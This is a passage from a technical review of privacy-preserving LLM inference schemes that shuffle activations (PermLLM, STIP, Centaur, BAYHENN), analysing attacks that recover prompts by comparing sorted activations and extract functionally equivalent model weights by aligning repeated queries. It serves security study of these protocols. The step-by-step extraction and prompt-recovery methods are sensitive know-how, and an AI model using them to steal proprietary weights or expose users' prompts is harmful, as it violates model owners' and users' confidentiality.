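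GELU-Net was mainly a system for training a shared model on several clients' data, so the weights change after every step. The client computes these changes itself, except for the learning rate that scales them, which it doesn't know. For a layer with m inputs and m outputs, the unknowns are m² weights, m biases and the learning rate. Each training step gives m equations. After m + 1 steps the client has m² + m equations, one too few, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the client can extract the layer after m + 2 steps. To prevent this, the server picks a random limit below m + 2 and moves on to another client when it reaches the limit, though it may return to the first client later.

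This defense relies on giving the client too few equations to determine the complete weight matrix, which leaves infinitely many possible matrices. However, after d independent queries to a fixed layer without a bias, the client can still predict the output for any weighted sum of those d inputs. In the 2 × 2 example, the single query (1, 0) reveals half the weights.

Letting a client return later is also safer in training than in ordinary inference, because other clients' updates change the weights in the meantime and the old equations no longer fit. In inference the weights are fixed, so a client can combine equations from separate sessions or pool them with other clients. The server would need a lifetime token limit that covers everyone who might cooperate. For GPT-2's first feed-forward layer, that limit would have to be below 769 tokens, which is less than one full-length prompt.

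A year later, Xie, Wu and Sun (2019), in *BAYHENN*, tried to remove the need for a limit by making the weights random. They used a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a variance for every weight instead of a single value. At the start of an inference, the server draws several complete sets of weights from these distributions (four in their test on handwritten digits) and runs the client's encrypted input through each resulting network. The client decrypts each network's activations, applies the nonlinear function to them, and averages the networks' predictions.

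On the digits, BAYHENN took 1.36 seconds and was 98.93% accurate, compared with 6.29 seconds and 99.05% for GAZELLE, a protocol that keeps the activations hidden. On images of breast tissue, BAYHENN took 4.17 seconds and GAZELLE took 21.64. Xie and colleagues based their security argument on the learning with errors problem, which asks for a secret vector given many equations that each contain a small random error. Much of modern encryption depends on this problem being hard. They argued that a client who sees the outputs of randomly varying weights faces the same difficulty.

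Wong, Ma and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Model with Error* that a semi-honest client can recover all the parameters of a single-layer BAYHENN model. A client that makes more queries or breaks the protocol can extend the attack to the whole model and obtain a copy as good as the Bayesian network. They conclude that BAYHENN's claimed security exceeds what learning with errors guarantees.

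The important difference is that learning with errors uses clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around. Suppose a secret weight is 3 and the client sends 100. With an error of at most 1, the answer is between 299 and 301, and dividing by 100 gives 3 almost exactly. On a clock with 17 positions, 300 becomes 11, and the client sees 10, 11 or 12. If it sees 11 and allows for an error of 1 either way, the secret could be 3, 11 or 12, so a small error in the answer can mean a large error in the secret. The client could still try every value for one unknown, but hundreds of unknowns have too many combinations to try. BAYHENN can't use this effect, because the client needs the true size of each activation to apply the nonlinear function.

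Bootle, Delaplace and colleagues (2018) proved in *LWE Without Modular Reduction and Improved Side-Channel Attacks Against BLISS* that learning with errors is much easier without modular reduction. Under mild conditions, it can then be solved efficiently unless the errors are enormously larger than the inputs. They applied this result to BLISS, a digital signature scheme that leaked noisy linear equations about its secret key. Earlier researchers had dismissed that leak because it looked like learning with errors. Bootle and colleagues used it to build an attack that works on every key, while the previous attack worked on about 7%.

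Without the clock, ordinary averaging removes the noise. Suppose a weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A client that sends the matching unit vector gets four values scattered around 2. After 2,500 repetitions it has 10,000 values, and their average is typically within 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001 of the mean. Their spread gives the variance, which was also meant to stay hidden. A client that can't choose the layer's input can use least squares on the inputs it gets, since the errors average out across different inputs too. In both cases, halving the error takes four times as many queries.

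More noise would slow this down, but the server can't add much without ruining its own predictions. Each of the four networks also has to work reasonably well, so a client that recovers just one of them has a usable model. If the server reuses the same four networks for every query, the client has four linear systems with no noise. Drawing new weights for every inference doesn't fully prevent recovery. An image network applies the same small filter at hundreds of positions. A 5 × 5 filter on a grayscale image has 25 weights and a bias, so one picture can give more than enough equations to solve for the weights drawn for that picture. In a transformer, the many tokens of a prompt would supply the equations in the same way.

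*Towards Secure and Practical Machine Learning via Secret Sharing and Random Permutation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites this attack as evidence that both GELU-Net-style and BAYHENN-style systems can leak model parameters. In the paper's own design, one party still computes the nonlinear functions on visible numbers, but the numbers are in a secret random order.

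## The shuffling defense and the argument for it

A client that sees unshuffled activations can solve Y = XW for W because it knows which column of W each entry belongs to. In a shuffling defense, the server hides this by putting the entries in a secret random order before the client sees them. The first entry of one output may belong to column 5 of W and the first entry of the next to column 900. The client can still compute the nonlinear layer, but it can no longer match entries across outputs to set up the equations.

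### Why the result stays correct

GELU and ReLU apply one rule to every entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the shuffle comes before or after them:

f(π[x]) = π[f(x)].

Here π[x] and xπ both denote the shuffled vector. ReLU turns (1, −2, 3) into (1, 0, 3). If the client receives the shuffled vector (−2, 3, 1), it returns (0, 3, 1), and the server, which knows the order, rearranges this into (1, 0, 3).

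In softmax and LayerNorm, each result depends on its own entry and on totals over the whole row, which stay the same when the row is reordered. If the exponentials of three scores are 1, 2 and 5, softmax gives 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. If they are reordered to 5, 1 and 2, the total is still 8, and softmax gives 5/8, 1/8 and 2/8. The mean and standard deviation in LayerNorm are also unaffected by order. The server can therefore reorder entries within a row or reorder whole rows, but it can't move an entry from one row to another. GELU acts on each entry separately, so the server can shuffle an entire matrix of activations.

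LayerNorm's trained weights complicate shuffling because each entry has its own weight. In PermLLM, Zheng and colleagues make these weights public. They argue that the weights are less than 0.01% of the model and usually close to 1. Making them public also lets the parties multiply their shares by the weights without communicating.

### PermLLM's three shuffles

PermLLM's exchange between client, server and helper adapts an earlier protocol called a secret-shared shuffle. Suppose the activation is (5, 2, 9), the server holds the share (1, 5, 7) and the client holds (4, −3, 2). The server's secret order turns (5, 2, 9) into (2, 9, 5). If the helper's random vectors are r = (10, 20, 30) and s = (3, 1, 4), the server's correction is Δ = rπ − s = (20, 30, 10) − (3, 1, 4) = (17, 29, 6). Ignoring wrapping, the messages are:

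1. The client subtracts r from its share and sends (−6, −23, −28).
2. The server adds its own share, which gives (−5, −18, −21), shuffles this into (−18, −21, −5), adds Δ and sends back (−1, 8, 1).
3. The client adds s and sees (2, 9, 5).

The client never sees the order, but the helper knows it, so a client that colludes with the helper can undo every shuffle.

Attention scores need a two-dimensional shuffle. When the model generates a token, each of its h attention heads produces one score for each of the n tokens so far. The server shuffles the n scores within each head's row, using a different order for every row, and then shuffles the rows. This gives h!(n!)^h possible arrangements. With two heads and three tokens, there are 2 × 6² = 72, and with 32 heads and ten tokens, there are about 2^815. PermLLM treats LayerNorm the same way, with one row per token.

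The last shuffle protects the word embeddings, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies its final activation by this matrix to get about 130,000 scores, one per possible next token. A client that collected many unshuffled score vectors would learn about the embeddings, which Zheng and colleagues consider worth protecting because others could use them to fine-tune their own models. The client therefore picks the next token from shuffled scores. To look up which token it picked, it encrypts a vector with a 1 in the chosen position and zeros elsewhere, which takes about 65 ciphertexts. The server multiplies this vector by a list of the true token numbers but cannot read the vector or the result, which the client decrypts. The client still learns one score and its token at every step.

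### Who sees the shuffled values

In PermLLM, the client sees the shuffled values, and the server's weights are the secret at risk. The same is true of SAFHIRE, which also gives an argument from differential privacy. PP-Stream, which Zheng and colleagues cite as a precedent, also computes nonlinear functions on shuffled numbers. It uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers, so the numbers go to whoever holds the decryption key, normally the owner of the input.

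Other designs reveal the values to a different party. In the 2021 design by Zheng and colleagues, two servers hold shares of the data and the model and agree on a secret order. A third server, which owns neither the data nor the model, receives the shuffled activations, applies the function and returns new shares. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a government or a privacy service could run this third server, and their security analysis mostly concerns what it could learn about the data.

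Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, divided the model's owner into a developer, who trained the model, and a cloud company, which runs it. They assume that the two do not collude. In their design, STIP, the developer shuffles the rows and columns of every weight matrix once and uploads the result. The user computes the embeddings x and sends them in shuffled order, xπ. For a query matrix W that the developer has turned into πᵀWπ₁, the cloud computes

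(xπ)(πᵀWπ₁) = xWπ₁,

because ππᵀ cancels. The cloud runs an ordinary transformer without encryption, and the user unshuffles the output. STIP can't hide the order of the tokens this way. A language model masks out later tokens in a fixed triangular pattern, and a shuffled copy of that pattern would reveal the order.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CENTAUR*, found a weakness in this design. The shuffles of Q and K cancel when the cloud computes the attention scores QKᵀ, so the scores are left unshuffled. An existing attack completely recovered the text of test inputs to BERT from such scores. Their system, Centaur, splits activations into shares held by the developer and the cloud. The developer sends its share to the cloud only at nonlinear layers, in shuffled form. The cloud also holds the shuffled weights.

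| System | Who sees shuffled activations | What that party already has | What the shuffle must hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2021 | A third server | Neither data nor weights | Mainly the data |
| PermLLM | The client | Its own prompt | The weights |
| SAFHIRE | The client | Its own input | The weights |
| STIP | The cloud | Shuffled weights | The prompt and the weights' original order |
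| Centaur | The cloud | Shuffled weights | The prompt and the weights' original order |

In STIP and Centaur, the client never sees an intermediate activation, so a client-side attack on the weights, such as the one by Li and colleagues, has no direct equivalent. The cloud doesn't need such an attack because it already holds weights that compute the same function as the originals. Luo and colleagues put the cloud's chance of recovering an original matrix at 1 in d!, where d is the length of an activation, but a copy with its neurons in another order works equally well. Their appendix lists the embedding matrix among the shuffled weights that the cloud receives, so Centaur's cloud appears to hold a complete working model.

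STIP's cloud lacks the embeddings and the shuffles for the input and output, but it could get them by posing as a user. In *STIP*, a later version of the work, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues call this "model functionality leakage". In their test, a simple linear model easily learned a fixed shuffle from pairs of original and shuffled embeddings. They now compute the embeddings inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, and multiply each token's vector by a random number that changes with every query. They report using STIP in production with their own 70-billion-parameter model.

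### The case for safety

The simplest argument is that an attacker would have too many orders to try. An activation with 4,096 entries has 4096! possible orders, which is more than 2^43250, compared with 2^128 possible values for a standard encryption key. In PermLLM, the attention scores have the fewest possible arrangements, but with 32 heads, the rows alone can be ordered in 32! ways, which is more than 2^117.

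An attacker could ignore the order and try every possible input until one produced the same set of numbers. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is no threat in PermLLM, because the user receives the numbers and already knows the input. In their 2021 design, the third server does not know the input, but it receives several data samples shuffled together, which makes it harder to tell which numbers belong to which sample.

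The second argument is statistical and uses distance correlation, which measures how strongly two random vectors depend on each other. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when one can be turned into the other by rotating, shifting and rescaling it. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and measured the distance correlation between the images and the activations. The distance correlation was about 0.8 without shuffling and about 0.03 with it.

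They also gave a theoretical reason for the drop. Shuffling a vector preserves the average of its entries and turns the rest into something close to random noise. The average of the entries of xW is a single weighted sum of the inputs. So, on average over random weights, a shuffled activation should have no higher distance correlation with the input than one random weighted sum of the input has. STIP and Centaur both rely on this result, and both cite earlier work that treats such drastic compression as protecting privacy. For STIP, Yuan and colleagues measured distance correlations from 0.14 for embeddings with 128 entries down to 0.017 for 8,192 entries.

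Luo and colleagues also attacked their own system. They gave the attacker full access to the developer's part of the model and ran three published attacks on activations from the first block of BERT and GPT-2. One attack trains a network to turn activations back into text. The other two adjust a dummy input until its activations match the observed ones. The table gives the average overlap between the recovered and original text for the large version of GPT-2, where 100% is a perfect copy.

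| Attack | Unshuffled | Shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIP, a trained inverter | 87.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| EIA, which searches over tokens | 91.0% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| BRE, which searches over embeddings | 75.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

On shuffled activations, the attacks did little better than on random numbers. Luo and colleagues then tried to recover the original order. Classifiers couldn't tell the entries of an activation apart because their distributions were so similar. Searches with a genetic algorithm and with gradient descent recovered at most 14.5% of the text, even with the five most frequent tokens already identified. A search guided by the true text, which no real attacker would have, recovered only 28%.

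### What the case leaves out

A large number of possible orders protects only against guessing. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has 26! keys, about 2^88, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because the substitute for a common letter is just as common. Luo and colleagues considered this comparison and argued that activations are harder to crack because the same token has a different activation in every context.

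The count also considers each shuffled vector separately, while a client may see thousands. Suppose the client receives (2.01, 9.00, 5.02) and later (5.01, 2.00, 9.01). It can match the entries by value without trying any of the six possible orders, and for 4,096 entries it could start by sorting both lists. This doesn't reveal the original order, but the client doesn't need it to extract a functionally equivalent model. The 3,072 neurons between GPT-2's two feed-forward layers can be in any order, as long as both weight matrices use the same one.

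Distance correlation has a different weakness. It is near 0 for a long list of unrelated numbers and a shuffled copy of that list, even though sorting both makes them identical. STIP's measurements fit this pattern, falling about eightfold as the length grows 64-fold, as expected for two unrelated lists. (The formula in the STIP paper defines another quantity, correlation distance, which would be close to 1 in this case.) A low value therefore shows that the positions no longer correspond, but is little evidence of what the values reveal.

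Zheng and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2021, when they used a hidden image's shuffled activation to search for similar images. The search worked for one very dark image when they shuffled its activation alone. They suggest this is because a mostly black image produces unusually small activations, and shuffling doesn't change the size of the numbers. With several images in a batch, the matches looked random.

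A more basic problem for PermLLM is that none of this evidence concerns the weights. The correlation results compare activations with the input, and Centaur's tests are attempts to reconstruct the input, which PermLLM's client already knows. Zheng and colleagues cite the earlier statistical results in PermLLM's defense but did not test whether a client could recover the weights.

### Recovering prompts from shuffled activations

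The first break came on the input side. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, recovered prompts from shuffled activations without first finding the order. Their attacker has the model's weights and a set of shuffled activations from one of its layers, one row per token, and wants to know which prompt produced them. It works through the prompt one token at a time:

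1. It runs every token in the vocabulary through the model as a one-token prompt, up to the layer in question.
2. It sorts the entries of each result and of each row it holds, and adds up the differences between them. The closest pair identifies the first token and its row.
3. It puts each possible second token after the first, runs the model again, and compares the newest row with the rows it has not yet matched. It then continues with the third token and so on.

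Sorting makes the order within a row irrelevant. If the attacker holds (2.01, 8.99, 5.00), a candidate of (5, 2, 9) differs from it by a total of 0.02 after both are sorted, while (5, 3, 8) differs by 1.98. The match does not have to be exact, so the comparison can tolerate the slightly different results that the same calculation can give on different hardware.

Shuffling the rows doesn't protect the prompt either. In the attacked models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the first token's row depends on a single token. The later rows' dependence on context doesn't stop the attacker, who already knows the first nine tokens when recovering the tenth and can reproduce its context exactly.

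A 50-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^250 possibilities, but the attacker, working token by token, has to test at most 5 million candidates. Thomas and colleagues used a language model to try likely tokens first, which cut the average to about 100 candidates per position. Decoding 50 tokens typically took around two minutes.

They tested the attack on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at six layers each, with 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. With the two-dimensional shuffle that PermLLM uses for LayerNorm, the attack recovered every token of 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts for Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% for Llama, depending on the layer. They did not demonstrate an attack on an unrestricted shuffle, which PermLLM can use for GELU and which also moves entries between tokens.

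Thomas and colleagues also explain why the distance-correlation argument failed to predict this. A single weighted sum can identify a token, because the attacker only has to pick the right candidate from a list, and different activations usually give different sums. The theoretical result is also an average over random weight matrices and covers one linear layer, not a trained transformer whose tokens influence each other. Centaur's tests missed the attack because none compared sorted values.

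The attack exposes the user's input, not the weights, which the attacker must already have in some form. It therefore threatens STIP and Centaur, where the cloud can generate candidates with the shuffled weights. STIP's cloud lacks the embeddings, but in many models the output layer contains the same numbers, and where it doesn't, the cloud could collect embeddings from repeated requests. Thomas and colleagues say Centaur's developer sees the shuffled values, whereas Centaur's own algorithms send them to the cloud. The attack would work for either party. The conference version, *Hidden No More*, presents the attack for models with openly available weights and proposes Cascade, which splits the prompt among several machines.

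Thomas and colleagues list PermLLM among the systems they break, since any party that has the weights and receives its shuffled activations could run the attack. In PermLLM as designed, however, the client receives those activations, and the client wrote the prompt. Unlike their attacker, a client that wants the weights knows the prompt but cannot run the model by itself, so it has no candidate activations to compare with the ones it sees. It can only compare shuffled activations with each other.

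## Aligning differently shuffled activations

Comparing shuffled activations with each other is useful if the model produces nearly the same activation many times. Li and colleagues get such activations by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Each activation arrives in a different secret order, but its numbers barely change, so the client can match them by value and put all the activations from a layer into one common order, which may not be the original.

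### What the attacker can see and do

The attacker is a semi-honest client that can send a moderate number of prompts of its choice. For each query, it receives the shuffled activations that enter and leave each linear layer, along with the final next-token probabilities. The server draws a new random order for every layer and every query. If the server kept the same order throughout, the activations would already be aligned, and the client could solve for the weights directly.

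Some designs also shuffle rows, so that the client can't tell which token an activation belongs to. This doesn't stop the attack, because the client can obtain activations that have only one row. A GPT-style model produces them when it generates text, since it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and processes one new token at a time. With other transformers, the client can send a single-token prompt. The attack uses activations from the same generation step of each response, because activations from different steps belong to different tokens.

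Shuffling does make extraction slower. Without it, the tokens of one long prompt could supply enough equations for GPT-2's first feed-forward layer. But two different tokens have quite different activations, and matching them by value would pair entries that have nothing to do with each other. The client therefore gets one usable vector per layer from each query. Li and colleagues used 16 times as many queries as the model's largest layer dimension, which comes to 32,768 for Pythia-70m and 49,152 for GPT-2. (The paper prints 49,512 for GPT-2, apparently with two digits swapped.)

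### Matching entries by value

Suppose the client holds two shuffled vectors, x′a and x′b, whose originals are nearly equal. Each entry of x′a has a partner in x′b that came from the same position in the original vectors. Shuffling moves numbers without changing them, so the partner should be the entry of x′b with the closest value.

Picking the closest value for each entry separately can cause conflicts. If x′a contains 0.500 and 0.504 and x′b contains 0.503 and 0.507, both entries of x′a are closest to 0.503. Li and colleagues therefore look for the best one-to-one matching of the whole vector. They give each possible pair a cost, the squared difference between its two values, and minimize the total:

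minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ M[i, j] · (x′a[i] − x′b[j])².

M[i, j] is 1 if entry i of x′a is matched with entry j of x′b, and 0 otherwise. M must be a permutation matrix, so that every entry is matched exactly once. The optimal matching minimizes the squared distance between x′a and the reordered x′b.

This is an assignment problem, like giving each of several workers one job at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly without trying every matching. Here is a small case, with the entries of x′a down the side, those of x′b across the top and the costs in the cells:

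| | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.30 | −1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.0625 | 0.2704 | **0.0001** | 2.2500 |
| −1.20 | 1.5876 | 4.1209 | 2.2500 | **0.0001** |
| 0.84 | 0.6084 | **0.0001** | 0.2916 | 4.1209 |
| 0.05 | **0.0001** | 0.6084 | 0.0625 | 1.5376 |

The four bold cells cover every row and column once, and their values sum to 0.0004. Rearranging x′b to match gives (0.30, −1.19, 0.83, 0.06), in the same order as x′a.

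The client could get the same answer by sorting. In increasing order, x′a is (−1.20, 0.05, 0.31, 0.84) and x′b is (−1.19, 0.06, 0.30, 0.83). Pairing the smallest with the smallest, the second with the second and so on gives the same four pairs. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) includes a short proof that this always works for single numbers with squared cost. Take two entries a ≤ b from one vector and two entries c ≤ d from the other. Pairing them crosswise, a with d and b with c, costs more than pairing them in order, by

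(a − d)² + (b − c)² − (a − c)² − (b − d)² = 2(b − a)(d − c),

which is never negative. Undoing a crossing therefore never raises the cost, and undoing all of them leaves the sorted matching. In the example, pairing 0.05 with 0.30 and 0.31 with 0.06 would cost 0.1250 instead of 0.0002.

Sorting is also much faster. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives its running time as proportional to n log n for n entries, while the Hungarian algorithm's grows with n³ in the worst case. For 3,072 entries, that is roughly 36,000 basic steps against 29 billion. Both methods produce the same matching apart from ties, so the client would do better to sort, as it has to align tens of thousands of vectors at every layer.

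Both methods always return a matching, even for two unrelated activations, and the client cannot tell from the result whether the pairs are correct. The attack therefore depends on getting activations that are already close.

### Near-copies from a repeated prompt

With an image model, a client could get activations close to the originals by changing a pixel very slightly. This works because neural networks are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that an activation changes by at most a fixed multiple of the input change. A language model's inputs are discrete tokens, so the client cannot change them slightly, and replacing one word changes a whole embedding vector. The client could instead alter the numbers it returns after a nonlinear layer, but a semi-honest client is not allowed to do this, and Li and colleagues note that permitting it would make the attack trivial.

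Repeating the same prompt can give different equations because secure truncation introduces a small random error, which makes the activations slightly different each time. At 18 fractional bits, the error is one unit of 2^−18, or about 0.0000038. Without this error, the activations would be easy to align, but every repetition would give the same equations.

The server can't easily stop the client from sending the same prompt repeatedly, because it never sees the prompt. It can count the client's queries but can't tell that they are all the same.

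Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues describe this kind of truncation as the most widely used approach in the literature on secure computation. Its precision varies. Li and colleagues take their 18-bit default from the SecretFlow-SPU framework, where the number of fractional bits is a setting (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *SecretFlow-SPU*). Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues report that several other systems use 12 to 16 bits. Li and colleagues also tested 14 and 16 bits but did not go down to 12, where a unit is 64 times larger than at 18.

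Not every protocol introduces random truncation error. Li and colleagues cite CrypTFlow2 as an example of one that does, but CrypTFlow2 removes the error with an extra secure comparison. Where the error first enters also matters. Li and colleagues point to operations such as "the LayerNorm in the embedding layer", but in linear-only encryption the client may compute LayerNorm itself, without truncation. If nothing is truncated before the first linear layer, that layer receives exactly the same input each time the client repeats the prompt, so the client gets only one equation per output. Later layers would still receive varying inputs.

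With 40-bit values in a 64-bit ring, the lowest-overhead form of truncation also fails badly about once in eight million uses. GPT-2's weight multiplications produce about 83,000 values to truncate per token, so roughly 1% of queries would contain a failure. A client would notice because the sorted vectors would be inconsistent with each other, and could discard those queries.

### Why some entries still change places

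Alignment works when the random errors are much smaller than the gaps between neighboring values in the sorted vector. Li and colleagues don't report these gaps, but we can roughly estimate them. Suppose a vector has 2,048 entries that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about the spread that LayerNorm produces. Neighbors near the middle of the sorted list are then about 0.0012 apart on average, over 300 times the 18-bit unit.

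Some pairs will be much closer than average. A vector of 2,048 entries contains about 2.1 million pairs, and under the same assumption four or five of them would be less than one unit apart at 18 bits. At 14 bits the unit is 16 times larger, so about 72 pairs would be less than one unit apart. A vector of 512 entries would have, on average, only 0.3 such pairs at 18 bits and 4.5 at 14 bits.

Sorting can mismatch entries whose values are close. Suppose two entries are 0.500010 and 0.500014 in one run, and random errors change them to 0.500013 and 0.500011 in the next. Sorting pairs 0.500010 with 0.500011 and 0.500014 with 0.500013. Both pairs are wrong, but these two entries of the aligned vector are each off by only 0.000002. Swapping two entries with the same value has no effect.

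More generally, a mismatch after sorting can make an entry wrong by at most twice the largest change between the two runs, so entries with very different values can't be confused unless the random errors are large. A mismatch in a layer's output affects only the columns of the weight matrix that belong to the confused entries. Mismatches in the input are more troublesome because the client has to invert the input matrix, which can spread an error in one entry to the rest of the solution.

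Repeating the prompt also makes the same pairs of activations close every time. Mismatches therefore tend to affect the same few neurons, and more repetitions won't necessarily average them out.

### How accurate the alignment was

Li and colleagues tested alignment on the two feed-forward layers at one depth of each model. The table gives the number of entries the client matched correctly, averaged over all collected vectors.

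| Model and layer | Vector | 14 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, first feed-forward | Input, 512 entries | 508 | 511 | 512 |
| | Output, 2,048 entries | 1,996 | 2,040 | 2,046 |
| Pythia-70m, second feed-forward | Input, 2,048 entries | 2,004 | 2,038 | 2,046 |
| | Output, 512 entries | 504 | 510 | 511 |
| GPT-2, first feed-forward | Input, 768 entries | 756 | 766 | 766 |
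| | Output, 3,072 entries | 3,052 | 3,066 | 3,070 |
| GPT-2, second feed-forward | Input, 3,072 entries | 3,056 | 3,068 | 3,070 |
| | Output, 768 entries | 762 | 764 | 764 |

At 18 bits, alignment is nearly perfect. For Pythia-70m's first feed-forward layer, the client matches all 512 input entries and all but two of the 2,048 output entries. At 14 bits, it misses 4 input entries and 52 output entries. The paper reports that fewer than 2% of entries are mismatched at every precision. This is a minor understatement, because at 14 bits the rate is 2.5% for the first layer's output and 2.1% for the second layer's input.

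The number of mismatches is close to the number expected from the estimate of close pairs, but their size is harder to explain. Li and colleagues report mean squared errors between about 10^−9 and 10^−6, measured against correctly aligned vectors, so only mismatches contribute. For the 2,048-entry output at 18 bits, the mean squared error is 4 × 10^−8. If just two mismatched entries account for all of it, each is off by about 0.006. An error that large requires some entries to change by at least 0.003, or about 800 units, between runs.

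One possible explanation is that truncation errors build up, since each layer passes on the errors in its input and adds its own. Another is that a few badly disturbed vectors dominate the average. Li and colleagues don't report how much the activations varied at each layer, so their results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the typical disturbance may not be the single unit of 2^−18 they describe when explaining the attack.

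It's also unclear how closely the test resembles an attack on a working system. The experimental setup specifies the models, the number of queries and the precisions, but no running implementation of a protocol that reveals shuffled activations to the client. SecretFlow-SPU wouldn't normally reveal them, because Ma and colleagues designed it to protect all intermediate results. The experiments show that alignment works given this kind of error, but they are weaker evidence that a particular system produces it.

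Larger models should be somewhat harder to align. The number of close pairs grows with the square of the vector's length, so the share of entries at risk grows in proportion to the length. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a 16,384-entry vector, as in the feed-forward network of a model with about 7 billion parameters, would have around 290 pairs within one 18-bit unit of each other, involving about 3.5% of its entries. This estimate covers only single-unit errors, and errors can build up over more layers in a deeper model.

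### Would PermLLM produce the same kind of error?

PermLLM is the clearest target for this attack, but the version Zheng and colleagues built uses floating-point numbers, so it has no truncation step and therefore no truncation error.

Masking introduces rounding error. The masks are about 100 times larger than the values they hide, and near 100, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2^−17 apart. Rounding to the nearest one can shift a value by up to 2^−18, which is also the unit in 18-bit fixed point. The activations get new masks for every inference, so the rounding errors should vary between repetitions of a prompt, as the attack requires.

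Some of the errors could be much larger because PermLLM's secure multiplication also adds and subtracts products of two masks, which are about 10,000 times the size of the true result. Near 10,000, rounding can shift a number by up to 0.0005. In a vector of 4,096 entries with a standard deviation of 1, neighboring values near the middle of the sorted order are only about 0.0006 apart. Errors of that size would mix up many more entries than in the tests by Li and colleagues. They would also make the repeated activations more varied, which helps when solving for the weights.

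These are estimates, and the attack on PermLLM's floating-point version remains untested. Zheng and colleagues call the rounding error negligible and report that PermLLM's output was identical to the original model's. The errors were therefore too small to change the generated text in their experiments, but much smaller differences would be enough for the attack. They also say that PermLLM could use integer shares instead. It would then need truncation, which would produce the errors that the attack relies on unless it was exact.

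## Reconstructing working weights from aligned activations

After alignment, the client holds two matrices for each linear layer. The rows of one are the layer's inputs from all the queries, and the rows of the other are the matching outputs. The columns of each matrix are in a consistent order that the client doesn't know. The client can still solve for the weights as it would with unshuffled activations. The rows and columns of the recovered weight matrix are out of order, but a model built from such matrices can compute the same function as the original.

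### Solving with both orders unknown

Let X and Y be the inputs and outputs in their original order, so that Y = XW. The client holds Xπ_in and Yπ_out, where π_in and π_out are the unknown orders. Solving the system gives

W′ = (Xπ_in)⁻¹(Yπ_out) = π_in⁻¹X⁻¹Yπ_out = π_in⁻¹Wπ_out.

The factor on the left reorders the rows of W, and the factor on the right reorders its columns. The weights keep their values. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, W had the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). If both orders swap the two entries, the client gets

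```
Xπ_in =  0 1      Yπ_out =  1 2      W′ =  3 0
         1 1                4 2            1 2
```

The unknown orders cancel when the client connects one layer to the next. Suppose GELU follows W, and a second linear layer V follows GELU. The client extracts V as π_out⁻¹Vπ_next, and its copy computes

GELU(xπ_in · π_in⁻¹Wπ_out) · π_out⁻¹Vπ_next = GELU(xW)π_out · π_out⁻¹Vπ_next = GELU(xW)Vπ_next.

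This is the correct result in the order π_next, which the following layer cancels. As a numerical check, suppose V is the column (1, 10) and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged, replaces GELU. For the input (1, 2), the original computes (2, 7) and then 2 × 1 + 7 × 10 = 72. The copy receives (2, 1) and computes (7, 2) and then 7 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 72.

The cancellation requires the output of W and the input of V to be in the same order. With GELU, this takes no extra work. The client applies GELU to the shuffled vector itself, so the result is in the same order, and the client only has to use the same query as its reference for both alignments.

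### What a complete copy has to match

The neurons between two feed-forward layers can have a different order in every block. Residual connections are less flexible, as Verma and Elbayad (2024) explain in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, where they reorder the neurons of separately trained models to average the weights. A residual connection adds a module's input to its output, so both vectors need the same order. Each module's result is the next module's input, so a single "residual order" has to run from the embeddings to the final layer.

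| Part of the model | Order in a working copy |
|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | Columns in the residual order |
| LayerNorm weights and biases | Residual order |
| Query, key and value projections | Rows in the residual order; columns and biases may move only within a head, with queries and keys in matching order |
| Output projection | Rows match the values; columns and bias in the residual order |
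| First feed-forward layer | Rows in the residual order; columns and bias in the block's own order |
| Second feed-forward layer | Rows in the block's own order; columns and bias in the residual order |
| Final output matrix | Matches the residual order |

Leaving even a small part of a model out of the reordering can change its output. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) reordered seven models by rules like these, and the scores for possible next tokens changed by at most 0.00013. When Sweeney added two bias vectors to a small model and left them in their old order, the scores changed by as much as 10.1.

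The client doesn't have to extract LayerNorm's trained parameters separately. If it solves for the map from the normalized vector to the next layer's output, the LayerNorm weights become part of W and the LayerNorm biases become part of that layer's bias.

Li and colleagues prove the cancellation for two consecutive layers and say that the same idea extends to the whole model. Residual connections complicate that extension. The server draws a new order at every LayerNorm, so the client's reference orders at consecutive LayerNorms are unrelated. The client can't match them by value either, because the module in between has changed the values.

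The attacker could probably match entries before and after the module by how they fluctuate across runs. The residual connection carries each entry forward, so an entry that is slightly high before the module will tend to be slightly high after it. Over tens of thousands of runs, the attacker should be able to identify the pairs from these correlations. Verma and Elbayad and Sweeney match neurons between models in a similar way, by computing correlations and then solving an assignment problem. Li and colleagues don't describe such a step, so it remains untested in this attack.

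Li and colleagues also report errors for only four kinds of weights: the combined query, key and value projections, the output projection, and the two feed-forward layers. A working model also needs embeddings, which account for about 39 million of GPT-2's 124 million parameters and about 51 million of Pythia-70m's 70 million. A client that sees the final probabilities in their normal order could use their logarithms to set up another linear system for the output matrix, which GPT-2 also uses for its embeddings. But Li and colleagues don't say whether their copies used extracted embeddings or the originals, and having the originals would help considerably.

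### Why near-copies make the solution unstable

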